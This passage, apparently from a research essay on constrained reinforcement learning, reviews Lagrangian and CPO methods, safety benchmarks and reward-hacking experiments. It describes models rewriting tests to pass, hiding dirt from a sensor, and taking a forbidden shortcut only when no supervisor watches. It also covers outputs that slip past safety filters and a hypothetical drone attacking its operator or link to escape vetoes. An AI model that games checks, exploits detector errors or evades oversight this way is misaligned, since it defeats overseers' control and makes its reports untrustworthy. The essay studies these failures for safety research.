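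In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explained the resulting oscillation with control theory. The multiplier is a running total of past excess cost, so it keeps rising while the cost is over the limit and peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, when the cost has come back down to the limit. By then the multiplier is too high, so the cost drops well below the limit and the multiplier then falls too far. Their remedy makes the multiplier respond to the current excess and its rate of change as well as to the total.

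Researchers are still working on multiplier oscillation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a widely recognised difficulty even with a single multiplier. The paper finds it worse when a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state, partly because the network can set the multiplier too high for safe states near hazards. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, traced part of the problem to the objective $L$, which is a straight line in $\lambda$ for a fixed policy, so the exact best response is to set the multiplier to zero or to its maximum. They replaced the straight line with a curve, and their agents met the average cost budget in all six settings they tested.

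A better controller still cannot remove the violations an agent commits before it knows what is forbidden, because a cost function returns a number only after the act. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its algorithm commits no violations after an initial phase of estimation, but the policies it runs during that phase may be unsafe. The total violation therefore has a fixed limit, however long training continues. Violations within that limit are harmless in a simulator, but on a live range they could mean harm to several operators.

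Strict enforcement from the start can also prevent an agent from learning the task. In *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024) built a small grid world in which the agent had to cross five tiles of cold river to reach its goal and was allowed to enter at most five. Two standard constrained algorithms learned to stay where they started, but both learned to cross when the limit began loose and tightened during training. That schedule makes sense for a river crossing, but with the drone it would mean letting the agent practise attacks on a simulated operator before it learned to stop. The designer would then depend on the later training to suppress a skill the agent already had.

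### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed their algorithm, CPO, to keep every policy during training within the budget, not just the last one. CPO calculates a new multiplier at each update, from an estimate of how that update will change the cost, instead of carrying one over from the previous round.

The estimate uses advantages. The advantage $A_R(s,a)$ is how much more return the agent can expect from action $a$ in state $s$ than from acting as its current policy usually does there, and $A_C(s,a)$ is the same quantity for cost. Given the current policy $\pi_k$, the next policy solves

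$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_R(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad D(\pi,\pi_k) \le \delta .$$

The first condition requires the new policy's predicted cost to be within the budget. The prediction uses states that the old policy visited, so it is reliable only if the new policy behaves similarly. The second condition keeps the two policies similar by limiting $D$, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. $\delta$ is the largest change allowed in one update.

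Achiam and colleagues proved that the true cost of the new policy then satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. The second term is the possible overshoot, and it can be large. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, which are ordinary values, it is about $1400\,\epsilon_C$. The drone's cost is at most 1 per episode, so the bound says nothing useful about it unless $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.0007. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it would have to be below about 0.08. In a state where the drone can shoot the operator, the advantage of shooting may be close to 1, so even a modest change in the probability of shooting would use up that allowance.

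The program that people run is further from a guarantee, because it solves the update only approximately:

- It replaces the reward and cost by straight-line approximations around the current policy, and the divergence by a quadratic one.
- It estimates all of these quantities from a limited sample of episodes.
- It shortens each step until the constraint holds, but it checks this on the sample estimates.
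- If an error takes the policy so far over budget that no allowed step satisfies the constraint, it makes an update that only reduces cost.

Achiam and colleagues expected such errors and added a safety margin by penalizing the agent both for being in an unsafe state and for the predicted chance of soon entering one. According to the survey by Wachi and colleagues, CPO has no theoretical guarantee of safety during or after training.

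In the original experiments, CPO nevertheless approximately enforced the constraint in all five combinations of robot and task, usually better than a Lagrangian method and without a loss of return. Fixed penalties left little room for error in choosing the coefficient. On the four-legged robot's circle task, a coefficient of 1 produced robots with huge constraint costs, and a coefficient of 5 produced robots that never learned to earn any reward.

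CPO also drove the cost almost directly to the limit rather than well below it. This follows from the formula, because whenever violations increase reward, the best permitted policy uses its whole budget. A designer should therefore set the budget at a level that is acceptable every time, rather than assume the agent will rarely reach it.

### Which kind of constraint suits an irreversible act?

Everything so far limits an average. The alternatives limit a probability, demand certainty, or apply the limit separately in every situation the agent can reach. With the number 0.1 in each of them, they have quite different consequences for the drone:

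| Kind of constraint | What it requires | What the drone may do |
|---|---|---|
| In expectation | At most 0.1 attacks per episode on average | Attack in one episode in ten |
| With high probability | At most a 10 per cent chance of any attack in an episode | Attack in one episode in ten |
| Almost surely | A total of at most 0.1 attacks, with probability one | Never attack |
| In every reachable state | At most 0.1 expected attacks after any state and action the policy can reach | Take small risks, but never attack deliberately |

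For killing the operator, the expected number of violations equals the chance of any violation, because the drone can kill its operator only once. The two differ for acts it can repeat. If the drone jammed the radio ten times in one mission out of a hundred, the average would be 0.1 jams per mission, but the chance of any jamming would be only 1 per cent. Wachi and colleagues state that the chance of at least one violation is never higher than the expected number. Limiting the expected number is therefore the safer choice, though neither limit rules out the act.

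A limit on the average also lets the agent choose when to attack. Suppose that in one mission out of ten the operator vetoes six strikes instead of four, and that the drone can tell which mission it is on. Obeying then scores 4 points instead of 6, so an attack gains 5.5 points instead of 3.5. With a budget of 0.1, the best policy attacks on all of the missions where the operator objects most and on no others.

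Discounting creates another loophole. CPO and many other methods discount future costs the same way as future rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an attack at step 230 counts as only 0.099, which is within a budget of 0.1. If enough vetoed targets remained at that point, the best policy could be to wait and then attack in every episode. An undiscounted cost or a budget of zero closes this loophole.

In theory, almost-sure constraints rule out the attack completely. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes Sauté RL, a method from Sootla and colleagues that adds the remaining budget to the agent's state and makes the reward minus infinity once the agent exceeds that budget. A working program has to use a finite penalty instead, so the guarantee again depends on the penalty being large enough and on training finding the best policy.

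Certainty can also be impossible to achieve. If any missile has a one-in-a-million chance of straying into the communication tower, a drone that must keep the tower intact with probability one may never fire. Zhou, Booher and colleagues developed a constraint that avoids this in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (2024). It requires

$$Q_C(s,a) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state and action that the policy can reach,}$$

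where $Q_C(s,a)$ is the expected future cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Their example is a narrow road where two cars meet. Entering it always carries some risk, so a rule that forbade every risky state would keep the car out, whereas theirs lets the car learn a safe way through.

This seems the most suitable of the four for an irreversible act such as destroying a link. It allows the drone to fire at a legitimate target near the tower, which has a very small $Q_C$, but forbids firing at the tower itself, which has a $Q_C$ close to 1, even if the drone would do so only once in a thousand missions. The limit also applies on the rare mission with many vetoes, so the drone cannot save its violations for that mission.

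However, the trained agents did not fully achieve what the formula requires. To make the problem solvable, Zhou and colleagues relaxed the requirement by weighting each state by how often the agent visits it, which weakens the protection in rarely visited states. Compared with earlier methods, collisions fell by 33 per cent in a task with moving obstacles, and violations fell by at least half in a driving simulator. These are good results for driving, but the method did not eliminate collisions or violations.

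### Benchmark results

Researchers usually test constrained algorithms on simulated robots. Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym, is the most common set of tests, and its usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. According to *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a method's return counts only if its expected cost is below 25.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for eight constrained algorithms and for PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. PPO exceeded the limit on all 20 navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to PPO, exceeded it on six. CPO exceeded it on twelve, and on one of them its cost was four times the limit. On the six tasks with a speed limit, CPO always stayed within the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it once, by 11 per cent. Overall, CPO, which bounds each update, broke the constraint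 more often than PPO-Lagrangian, which does not. But PPO-Lagrangian oscillated more during training, with more periods far above and far below the limit.

More recent results are better for PPO-Lagrangian. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a faster benchmark with eight tasks at three difficulty levels and trained each agent for 500 million steps. The table shows the share of the 24 task-level combinations in which each method finished with an average cost below 25.

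| Method | Treatment of cost | Finished within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 25% |
| PPO-Cost | Subtracts a fixed penalty | 50% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 58% |
| P3O | Increases the penalty after violations | 71% |
| PPO-PID | Uses the more responsive multiplier of Stooke and colleagues | 79% |
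| FOCOPS | Limits the size and expected cost of each update | 83% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Uses an ordinary multiplier | 96% |

The fixed penalty and PPO-Lagrangian both scored 88 per cent at the easiest level, but at the hardest the fixed penalty scored 25 per cent and PPO-Lagrangian 100. This supports adjusting the penalty during training, since a penalty large enough for one task can be too small for a harder one. PPO-Sauté, which aims to satisfy the constraint with certainty, did much worse than methods that aim to satisfy it only on average, so how strictly a constraint is formulated is a poor guide to what a trained agent will do.

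PPO-Lagrangian gave up some return to achieve this record, and it rarely had the best return among the methods that met the limit. Its final results also leave out violations earlier in training. Tomilin and colleagues examined training for four of the methods on a task in which a humanoid robot must keep below a speed limit. All four finished within the limit, but three of them, including PPO-Lagrangian, had exceeded it earlier. P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the entire budget.

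Tighter cost limits are harder to combine with useful behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a limit of 20 to six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's average costs ranged from 18.5 to 20.8, but every method's return fell to almost nothing on two of the tasks. *SGPC* (2026) tests limits of 25, 15 and 5. All of these are well above zero, the limit that a rule against killing people requires.

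None of the tasks in Safety-Gymnasium or *CRAX* includes an operator who can stop the agent or a communication link the agent could damage. The robots run, circle, push boxes, press buttons, reach for targets and catch balls. The constraints cover touching obstacles, entering hazardous areas, moving fragile objects, leaving a boundary, going too fast, rising too high, and putting a foot or a finger joint where it should not be. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully covered constraints that concern people working with AI. DeepMind's older *AI Safety Gridworlds* has a task with an off switch, but these comparisons do not use it.

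The missing operator also limits what we can infer from the percentages. A robot that moves too fast incurs a cost at every step, so the algorithm gets plenty of feedback and a short test gives a good estimate of the average. A drone could attack its operator at most once per episode, and a well-trained one would rarely try. Tomilin and colleagues evaluated each final policy on 128 episodes. A drone that attacked in 1 per cent of episodes would have a 28 per cent chance of completing all 128 without an attack. A tester would need about 3,000 episodes without an attack to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand.

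## What happened in experiments that penalised one exploit?

The benchmark tasks fix the forbidden events in advance and do not test whether an agent switches to an exploit that is not on the list. To check this, an experimenter needs both a proxy reward, which the agent receives in training and can cheat, and a true reward, which measures whether the agent did what the designer wanted and is hidden from it in training. Several experiments now have both.

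### A cleaning robot with two ways to cheat

The simplest experiment is in Osei (2026), *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot moves around a 25-cell grid with dirt in four cells and a bin in one. It can vacuum up dirt, carry one unit at a time and empty it into the bin. It can also lay a rug over dirt. The proxy reward is the number of cells that do not look dirty to a cheap sensor. The true reward is the number of units of dirt that reach the bin.

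The robot can fool the sensor in two ways. It can cover dirt with a rug, or pick up a unit and never deliver it. Either raises the count by one, as honest disposal does, but takes less walking. Osei first confirmed this with hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. A policy that covered dirt ended with an average count of 24.0 and no deliveries, while an honest policy ended with an average count of 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries.

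Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor's count for 500 episodes of 40 steps. Its final policy covered two cells and delivered nothing. A second network also paid a cost that named both exploits:

$$c_t = [\text{covers dirt at step } t] + [\text{still carries dirt at the last step}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Each unit of cost subtracted a fixed 2 points from the training reward. After 800 episodes this robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

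| | Trained on the sensor alone | Trained with the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cells covered | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered (true reward) | 0 | 2 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in the sensor's count | 2 | 3 |
| Final count, as reported | 23 | 23 |

### Why the cost measures the cheating exactly

Over any episode, whatever the policy, the rise in the sensor's count satisfies

$$\text{proxy} = \text{true} + \text{cost}.$$

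The proof considers each unit of dirt separately. A delivered unit adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward. A unit that is covered, or that the robot still holds at the end, adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost. An untouched unit, which Osei's proof leaves out, adds nothing to any of the three. No unit can end in two of these ways, so the equation holds for each unit and therefore for the sum.

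The identity also explains why a penalty of 2 is large enough. Leave aside discounting and the small extra reward that Osei gave the robot for moving towards dirt or the bin. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the robot's total is

$$\text{proxy} - \lambda\,\text{cost} = \text{true} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{cost}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, the robot earns exactly the true reward, although nobody gave it a signal for deliveries. If $\lambda$ is above 1, cheating is worse than leaving the dirt on the floor, so no cheating policy can beat the best honest one, and the cost meets the coverage condition. Osei also showed that if a hard constraint stops the robot after $K$ units of cost, the true reward is at least the proxy minus $K$ in every episode, not only on average. Osei has not yet trained a robot under such a cap.

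A list of bans works unusually well in this world. Because the robot carries one unit at a time, it must deliver at least three units to clear all four cells without using rugs. A ban on rugs alone would therefore have let it cheat on only one unit. The drone has no such limit, since destroying the tower makes every vetoed target available at once.

### What the cleaning result leaves open

One of the reported figures is inconsistent with the others. The sensor's count starts at 20 (25 cells minus four dirty ones and the bin). For the robot trained with the cost, a rise of 3 gives the reported 23. For the other robot, a rise of 2 should give 22, but Osei reports 23. If 23 is right, that robot must also have picked up a unit and kept it, and its cost was 3. The identity holds and deliveries stay at zero either way, so the main comparison is unaffected, but it is unclear whether the final policy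 used one exploit or both.

The robot trained with the cost had not entirely stopped cheating either. It covered nothing, so its remaining unit of cost must come from dirt it picked up and never delivered. This contradicts Osei's description of the final policy as free of abandonment. Osei blames the unfinished work on clumsy navigation.

Discounting may have contributed, because training valued a reward 5 per cent less for every step of delay. Picking up a unit of dirt earned 1 point immediately, while the 2-point penalty for still holding it came at the end of the episode. With 14 or more steps to go, that penalty was worth less than 1 point, so picking up dirt and keeping it was worth more than leaving it alone. The robot's input also contained no clock, so it couldn't tell when the penalty was due. Delivering the unit would have been better still, but the robot had to learn how.

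The robot had a lot of help in learning that, because half of every training batch came from 20 recorded episodes of cleaning without the exploit. In an earlier version, the program kept these demonstrations in the same memory as the robot's own experience, which eventually overwrote them. The true reward then fell back towards that of the robot trained on the sensor alone, even though the penalty was still in force. A penalty removes the incentive to use the exploit, but a robot can also avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

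The two robots therefore differed in the penalty, the demonstrations and the length of training. Osei did not report a run with demonstrations but no penalty, which would have separated their effects. All training used one layout, and the penalty's weight was fixed, so the experiment doesn't test an adjustable multiplier. It does show that a robot can learn honest behaviour without direct access to the true reward, if the designer knows every exploit and can demonstrate the alternative.

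### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Osei had built in both exploits and so knew what they were. People who train language models rarely know the exploits in advance. They often score answers with a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer, and such networks tend to favour long answers. An obvious remedy is to penalise length.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else changes when the charge works. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with the reward

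$$R_{\text{model}} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100},$$

where a token is a word or part of a word. They used $\lambda$ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value and 600 training steps per run. Their training method was GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
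| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so the penalty would have looked successful to someone who checked only length and MMLU.

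The runs without a penalty kept the original model's confidence and accuracy, so the damage came from the penalty rather than from training in general. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because the optimisation pressure moved from length to another feature that the reward model also favours. Hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to treat unhedged answers as confident.

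Some of the damage may have occurred because a model with fewer words has less room to work out an answer. Its accuracy would fall even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores. The evidence that the penalty did harm elsewhere is stronger than the evidence for why.

Sycophancy showed no statistically significant change in the training runs, although it seemed to offer the model another way to reduce the length penalty. In a separate analysis of 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users who were at fault in a dispute, the responses that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

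### Why a fixed test set can miss the shift

Developers usually test a correction to a reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on such a set can reliably distinguish an improvement from a harmful shift, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

Their proof uses a simple model. Give each answer a length $x_1$, a confidence $x_2$ and a quality $x_3$. The faulty reward is $x_1+x_2+x_3$, the corrected one is $x_2+x_3$, and people want only $x_3$. Before training, the language model's answers follow a normal distribution in which $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of $x_i$ and $x_j$, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Training maximises the reward minus a charge, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. Removing length from the reward then changes the average answer by

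$$\Delta\,\text{confidence} = -\frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta\,\text{quality} = -\frac{\Sigma_{13}}{\beta}.$$

Both changes depend on how the other features correlate with length in the model's own answers. If $\Sigma_{13}$ is −½, longer answers are worse and the correction raises quality by $1/(2\beta)$, whereas if it is +½, the correction lowers quality by the same amount. The test set contains other answers, in which the three features are unrelated, so every score on it is the same in both cases. The full proof uses four starting models, each leading to a different outcome: a clean success, a success with a shift in confidence, a harmful shift, and a loss of quality with no shift.

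The theorem applies only when the test set differs from the starting model's own answers. If testers use the starting model's answers and know $\beta$, they can reweight those answers to estimate what training will do, though the estimate is poor when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

Testers can tell the four outcomes apart, according to a companion theorem, by examining the outputs of models trained with and without the correction. This is almost true by definition, because the testers would be measuring the quantities that define the outcomes. The theorem also covers only listed features. The researchers found overconfidence in the experiment because they measured it, and they would have missed a shift to a feature they didn't measure. Similarly, a designer who tests a drone's new constraint on recordings of old missions could miss flights towards the tower,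 because the recordings contain few of them and nobody may have logged them.

Other evidence counts against judging a model before its training. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models in three environments that the models could exploit. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become misaligned, but a sycophancy score did when the exploit depended on guessing what the user wanted to hear.

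Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. None had enough published evidence to show that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Five showed a fall in true reward in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. For another 12, researchers reported an improvement in the trained model but did not track a stated set of other features. For the remaining 13, they did not measure the change in true reward after training. The problem with these last 25 methods is mostly missing evidence, and many of them may work well.

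In one of the repeated tests, the correction did well on the measure used to check it, reducing the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole set of answers. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original one.

### Penalties that carried over

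*Countdown-Code* reports a better result, as its penalty also reduced cheating outside the training task. The experiment's design helps explain why. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it may edit both. It can solve the puzzle, rewrite the test so that everything passes, or change the numbers or the target to make the puzzle easy.

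The models cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first learned from about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2 per cent of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, it cheated on 96 per cent of puzzles, nearly always by rewriting the test. A smaller model that had seen no such examples cheated on about 60 per cent, always by changing the target. Making the test file read-only would block the larger model's method but not the smaller model's.

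The penalty covered both tricks, because every cheat in this environment requires tampering with a file, which a simple comparison with the original detects. A correct solution earned 1, a successful cheat earned $1-p$, and a failure earned 0, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The larger model's cheating fell below 20 per cent, and the model kept improving at the puzzles. Telling the model not to cheat also suppressed cheating, but a strict version of the instruction reduced its correct solutions to zero.

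Even under the heaviest penalty, a cheat on a puzzle that the model cannot solve still earns 0.25, while an honest failure earns nothing. The penalty probably worked because GRPO compares several attempts at the same puzzle, so a correct attempt lowers a cheat's relative score. This requires the model to solve a fair share of the puzzles, which may explain why some cheating remained.

On the other programming tests, the penalty reduced a kind of cheating it had not targeted. The models cheated on these tests by copying the answers to visible tests into their programs. One model, asked for the largest proper divisor of a number, wrote a program that always returned 1, the answer in both visible tests. The penalty brought the rate of this cheating down to 15 per cent on HumanEval and 3 per cent on LeetCode, whereas substitution would have raised it.

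Before this training, the larger model cheated on only 3 per cent of the HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests. After training with the penalty, it still cheated five times as often. The penalty seems to have kept training from strengthening a general habit of cheating, rather than taught the model a general rule against it.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used a more elaborate method to find exploits within the reward. They compared a language model's answers before and after preference training and inferred a reward that would explain the difference. They then split that reward into thousands of small features and marked those that were unusually active in known examples of cheating. For models that padded their answers, they found 22 such features in four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and list-like filler. A penalty based on all 22 covers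 much more than one based on word count.

One of their remedies is a true constrained method. It maximises the rest of the reward while keeping the marked features' average contribution below a budget, typically 10 to 20 per cent of the original level. A multiplier rises and falls to enforce the budget, as in Lagrangian training. In a test with a known true reward, the method reduced the gap between proxy and true reward from 1.86 to 0.45, while an ordinary length penalty reduced it only to 1.32. In a separate test of excessive caution, the model refused 8.8 per cent of harmless requests, down from 23.4 per cent, and refused harmful requests about as often as before.

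A fixed penalty on the same features did slightly better on both measures, with a gap of 0.41 and a refusal rate of 8.2 per cent. The gain therefore came from describing the cheating better, and the adjustable multiplier added little except that it removed the need to tune the penalty by hand.

However, the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of cheating to find the features, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against exploits nobody expects. Their main comparison also does not measure confidence. Since the method penalises some caveats, it could cause the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues found, and the comparison would not show it.

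### Looking for the other routes first

A designer can search for exploits instead of waiting for training to reveal them. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of large language models, describes an organised search. The models learned to repair software by working on old versions of public projects, and they earned reward when their repairs passed the tests. Because the real repairs were already public, a model could look one up instead of working it out.

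The models found many ways to look up an existing fix. One model, asked to fix a fault in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and read the corrected code. Others downloaded the repaired file, copied the project's latest version or read the discussion of the original fault. These methods are close substitutes in Yudkowsky's sense, because each leads to the same answer and blocking one leaves the others available.

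Xiaomi cut off network access to the published repairs and removed later versions, build logs and other leftovers from the training environments. A separate "hack agent" then tried to cheat in each environment, starting from known tricks and looking for new ones. It found many exploits that the developers had not seen in training and that their clean-up had missed. The developers closed these and ran the agent again, which found more. They repeated this until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

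This is the most direct attempt among these experiments to meet the coverage condition, and it removes opportunities to cheat instead of penalising their use. For the drone, the equivalent would be a second agent rewarded in the simulator for getting a strike past a veto. But a failed search shows only that this searcher found nothing, so Xiaomi kept auditing the models during training, in case they discovered new cheats as they improved, and gave confirmed cheats a reward of zero. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout. That figure excludes cheats the grader missed, and with about 25,000 attempts per training step, 2 per cent would still be 500.

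Training also appeared to encourage workarounds that the search did not cover. In models trained without a detailed grader, Xiaomi's audits found a growing amount of code that suppressed errors or relaxed its own checks, among other workarounds that made passing the tests more likely. This code was poorly made, but it did not rely on stolen answers. Models trained with the grader, which compared the quality of passing solutions, tended to write smaller and more precise repairs.

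### More training on the same faulty reward

Better training is unlikely to help if nobody corrects the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds to text and trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the tasks. In one task, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The model can see whether a supervisor is present, and loses points for crossing the tile only if one is. The hidden true reward penalises the crossing in both cases.

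The 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40 points on the reward it received and about 25 on the hidden reward, in a run that ended before training had converged. Forty is close to the maximum, so the model can have lost very few points to penalties. It must mostly have taken the longer route when the supervisor was watching and the shortcut when it was not. The 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar gap in two of three runs, scoring about 25 points on the reward it received and 10 on the hidden one.

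Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, in which the models settle on a rewarding strategy before they discover the safe one. Two remedies, assigning credit to single steps and giving the models a longer memory of past moves, made no difference. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. A small bonus for varied output had no effect, and a large one ruined training.

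Poor exploration is a doubtful explanation for the behaviour in Absent Supervisor. When the supervisor is absent, the long way takes extra steps and earns no extra reward, so a model that explored perfectly would still take the shortcut. The remedies changed how the model learned but not its incentive to take the shortcut.

In Boat Race, a similar task, a boat should complete laps but earns points for crossing arrows. The trained models moved back and forth over a single arrow, earning about 22 points but a hidden score near zero. A much larger model, with no training on the task, completed laps and received 24 points. Because these rewards are so close, training would have favoured laps only slightly even if the smaller models had found them.

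Eshuijs and colleagues found that larger models exploited some environments less harmfully than smaller models did, and others more harmfully. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian and McCarthy (2026) found that training for better reasoning increased specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective while missing its purpose.

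### What separates the successes from the failures

What the penalty covered explains more of the difference than the choice between a fixed penalty and an adjustable constraint, which explains little. Osei's penalty covered both ways of fooling the sensor, and the one in *Countdown-Code* applied to any tampering with the files. The length penalty covered only one of several features that the reward model favoured, and the penalty in Absent Supervisor applied only when somebody was watching. Osei and *Countdown-Code* both used fixed penalties, and in the only direct comparison with an adjustable constraint, by Beigi and colleagues, the fixed penalty did slightly better.

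The agent also needs an honest way to earn reward that it can find. Osei supplied demonstrations, and the models in *Countdown-Code* could already solve many of the puzzles. The drone, by contrast, can easily obey a veto but earns nothing for doing so, and no amount of skill will recover the points for the target it has to leave alone. A penalty large enough to make cheating less attractive than a good honest solution may be too small when the honest option is to give up the reward.

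Even the successful penalties left some cheating. It amounted to one unit of dirt in Osei's world and affected up to a fifth of the puzzles in *Countdown-Code*. In a programming exercise, a developer can tolerate that, inspect the results and train again.

These tasks also differ from the drone's. Their agents fooled a sensor, rewrote a test, pleased a reward model or looked up an answer. Such cheating corrupts the report of how well the agent did, which is itself an oversight channel, but it does not stop anyone from intervening. Absent Supervisor comes closest, though the model there only takes advantage of the supervisor's absence and can't cause it. Çağatan and Zhao's collection includes a task with an off switch, but they did not train any model on it.

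## What if the constraint signal is wrong, or the agent can change it?

In Osei's cleaning world, the cost counted every cheat correctly and the robot could not interfere with it. Elsewhere, a constraint depends on a detector, such as a classifier that checks the drone's video for attacks on its own side, and on a channel that carries the detector's reports to the learning algorithm. The detector may misjudge some behaviour, or the drone may alter or block the reports. These faults need different remedies, because the drone may still be able to switch off an accurate detector, and a secure channel can still carry mistaken reports.

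### How selection finds a filter's mistakes

Suppose the drone's planner draws flight plans at random, discards those that a classifier judges unsafe, and flies the remaining plan with the highest predicted return. One plan in a thousand destroys the communication tower in a way the classifier fails to recognise. With a single draw, the chance of flying such a plan is about 0.1 per cent. With 3,000 draws, the planner has a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one, and it will then fly such a plan because it is worth 9 points, while every obedient plan is worth 6.

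In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) use the term "safety hacking" for cases where the selected output passes a learned safety test but violates the true requirement. They studied systems in which a language model writes $N$ answers, a safety model filters them, and a reward model picks the best of those left. The filter lets through some unsafe answers. Picking the highest reward then favors these answers if unsafe answers are more likely than safe ones to have extremely high scores.

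To see how the two stages combine, choose any score $t$. Let $q_s$ be the probability that one sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$, and let $q_u$ be the same probability for an unsafe answer. The probability of selecting an unsafe answer is then at least

$$(1-q_s)^N - (1-q_s-q_u)^N .$$

The left-hand term is the probability that no safe answer scores above $t$. Subtracting the probability that no accepted answer, safe or unsafe, scores above $t$ leaves the probability that only unsafe answers do, in which case one of them must win.

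In the simplest case there are only two possible answers. The model gives the unsafe one with probability $\varepsilon$, the filter accepts both, and the reward model slightly overrates the unsafe one. The system therefore returns it whenever it appears among the samples, which has probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N \;\ge\; 1-e^{-N\varepsilon}.$$

The chance of failure is 63 per cent with about $1/\varepsilon$ samples and 95 per cent with $3/\varepsilon$. The average errors of both models are proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so however small a designer makes them, the failure is still possible and only takes more samples to find.

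The reward model has to make a mistake in that example, because the two answers are equally useful. The drone earns more points by destroying the tower even without such a mistake, so any plan to destroy it that passes the filter already has an advantage.

Wachi and colleagues first tested the mechanism with simulated answers. One accepted answer in 40 was unsafe, and the reward model's errors were five times as large for unsafe answers as for safe ones. The rate of safety hacking rose from 0.023 with one sample to 0.9996 with 8,192, and the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the accepted answers kept the rate near its starting level. When the errors were equally large for safe and unsafe answers, the rate fell to zero by 32 samples. Drawing many samples is therefore dangerous only if unsafe answers tend to get the highest scores.

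The effect was much smaller with real language models. The researchers drew 256 answers to each of 714 test prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. With one reward model, safety hacking rose from 9.1 per cent at one sample to 13.4 per cent at 256. With another, it fell to 6.8 per cent, using the same answers and filter. A separate classifier judged which answers were truly unsafe, so some of these cases may be the classifier's errors rather than the filter's.

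One remedy is to choose at random among the accepted answers, with only a moderate preference for high scores. In the simulation, this kept the rate between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent however many samples the system drew. It limits amplification but cannot remove the contamination, and 2 per cent is far too high for attacks on an operator. With the better reward model, it did worse than simply taking the top score, selecting unsafe answers 8.7 per cent of the time against 6.8 per cent.

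All of this selects among a language model's samples without training the model, so its last answer is no more likely to be unsafe than its first. Wachi and colleagues suggest that methods that use earlier scores to steer later attempts may amplify a filter's errors more, but their results do not cover such methods.

### Training against an imperfect detector

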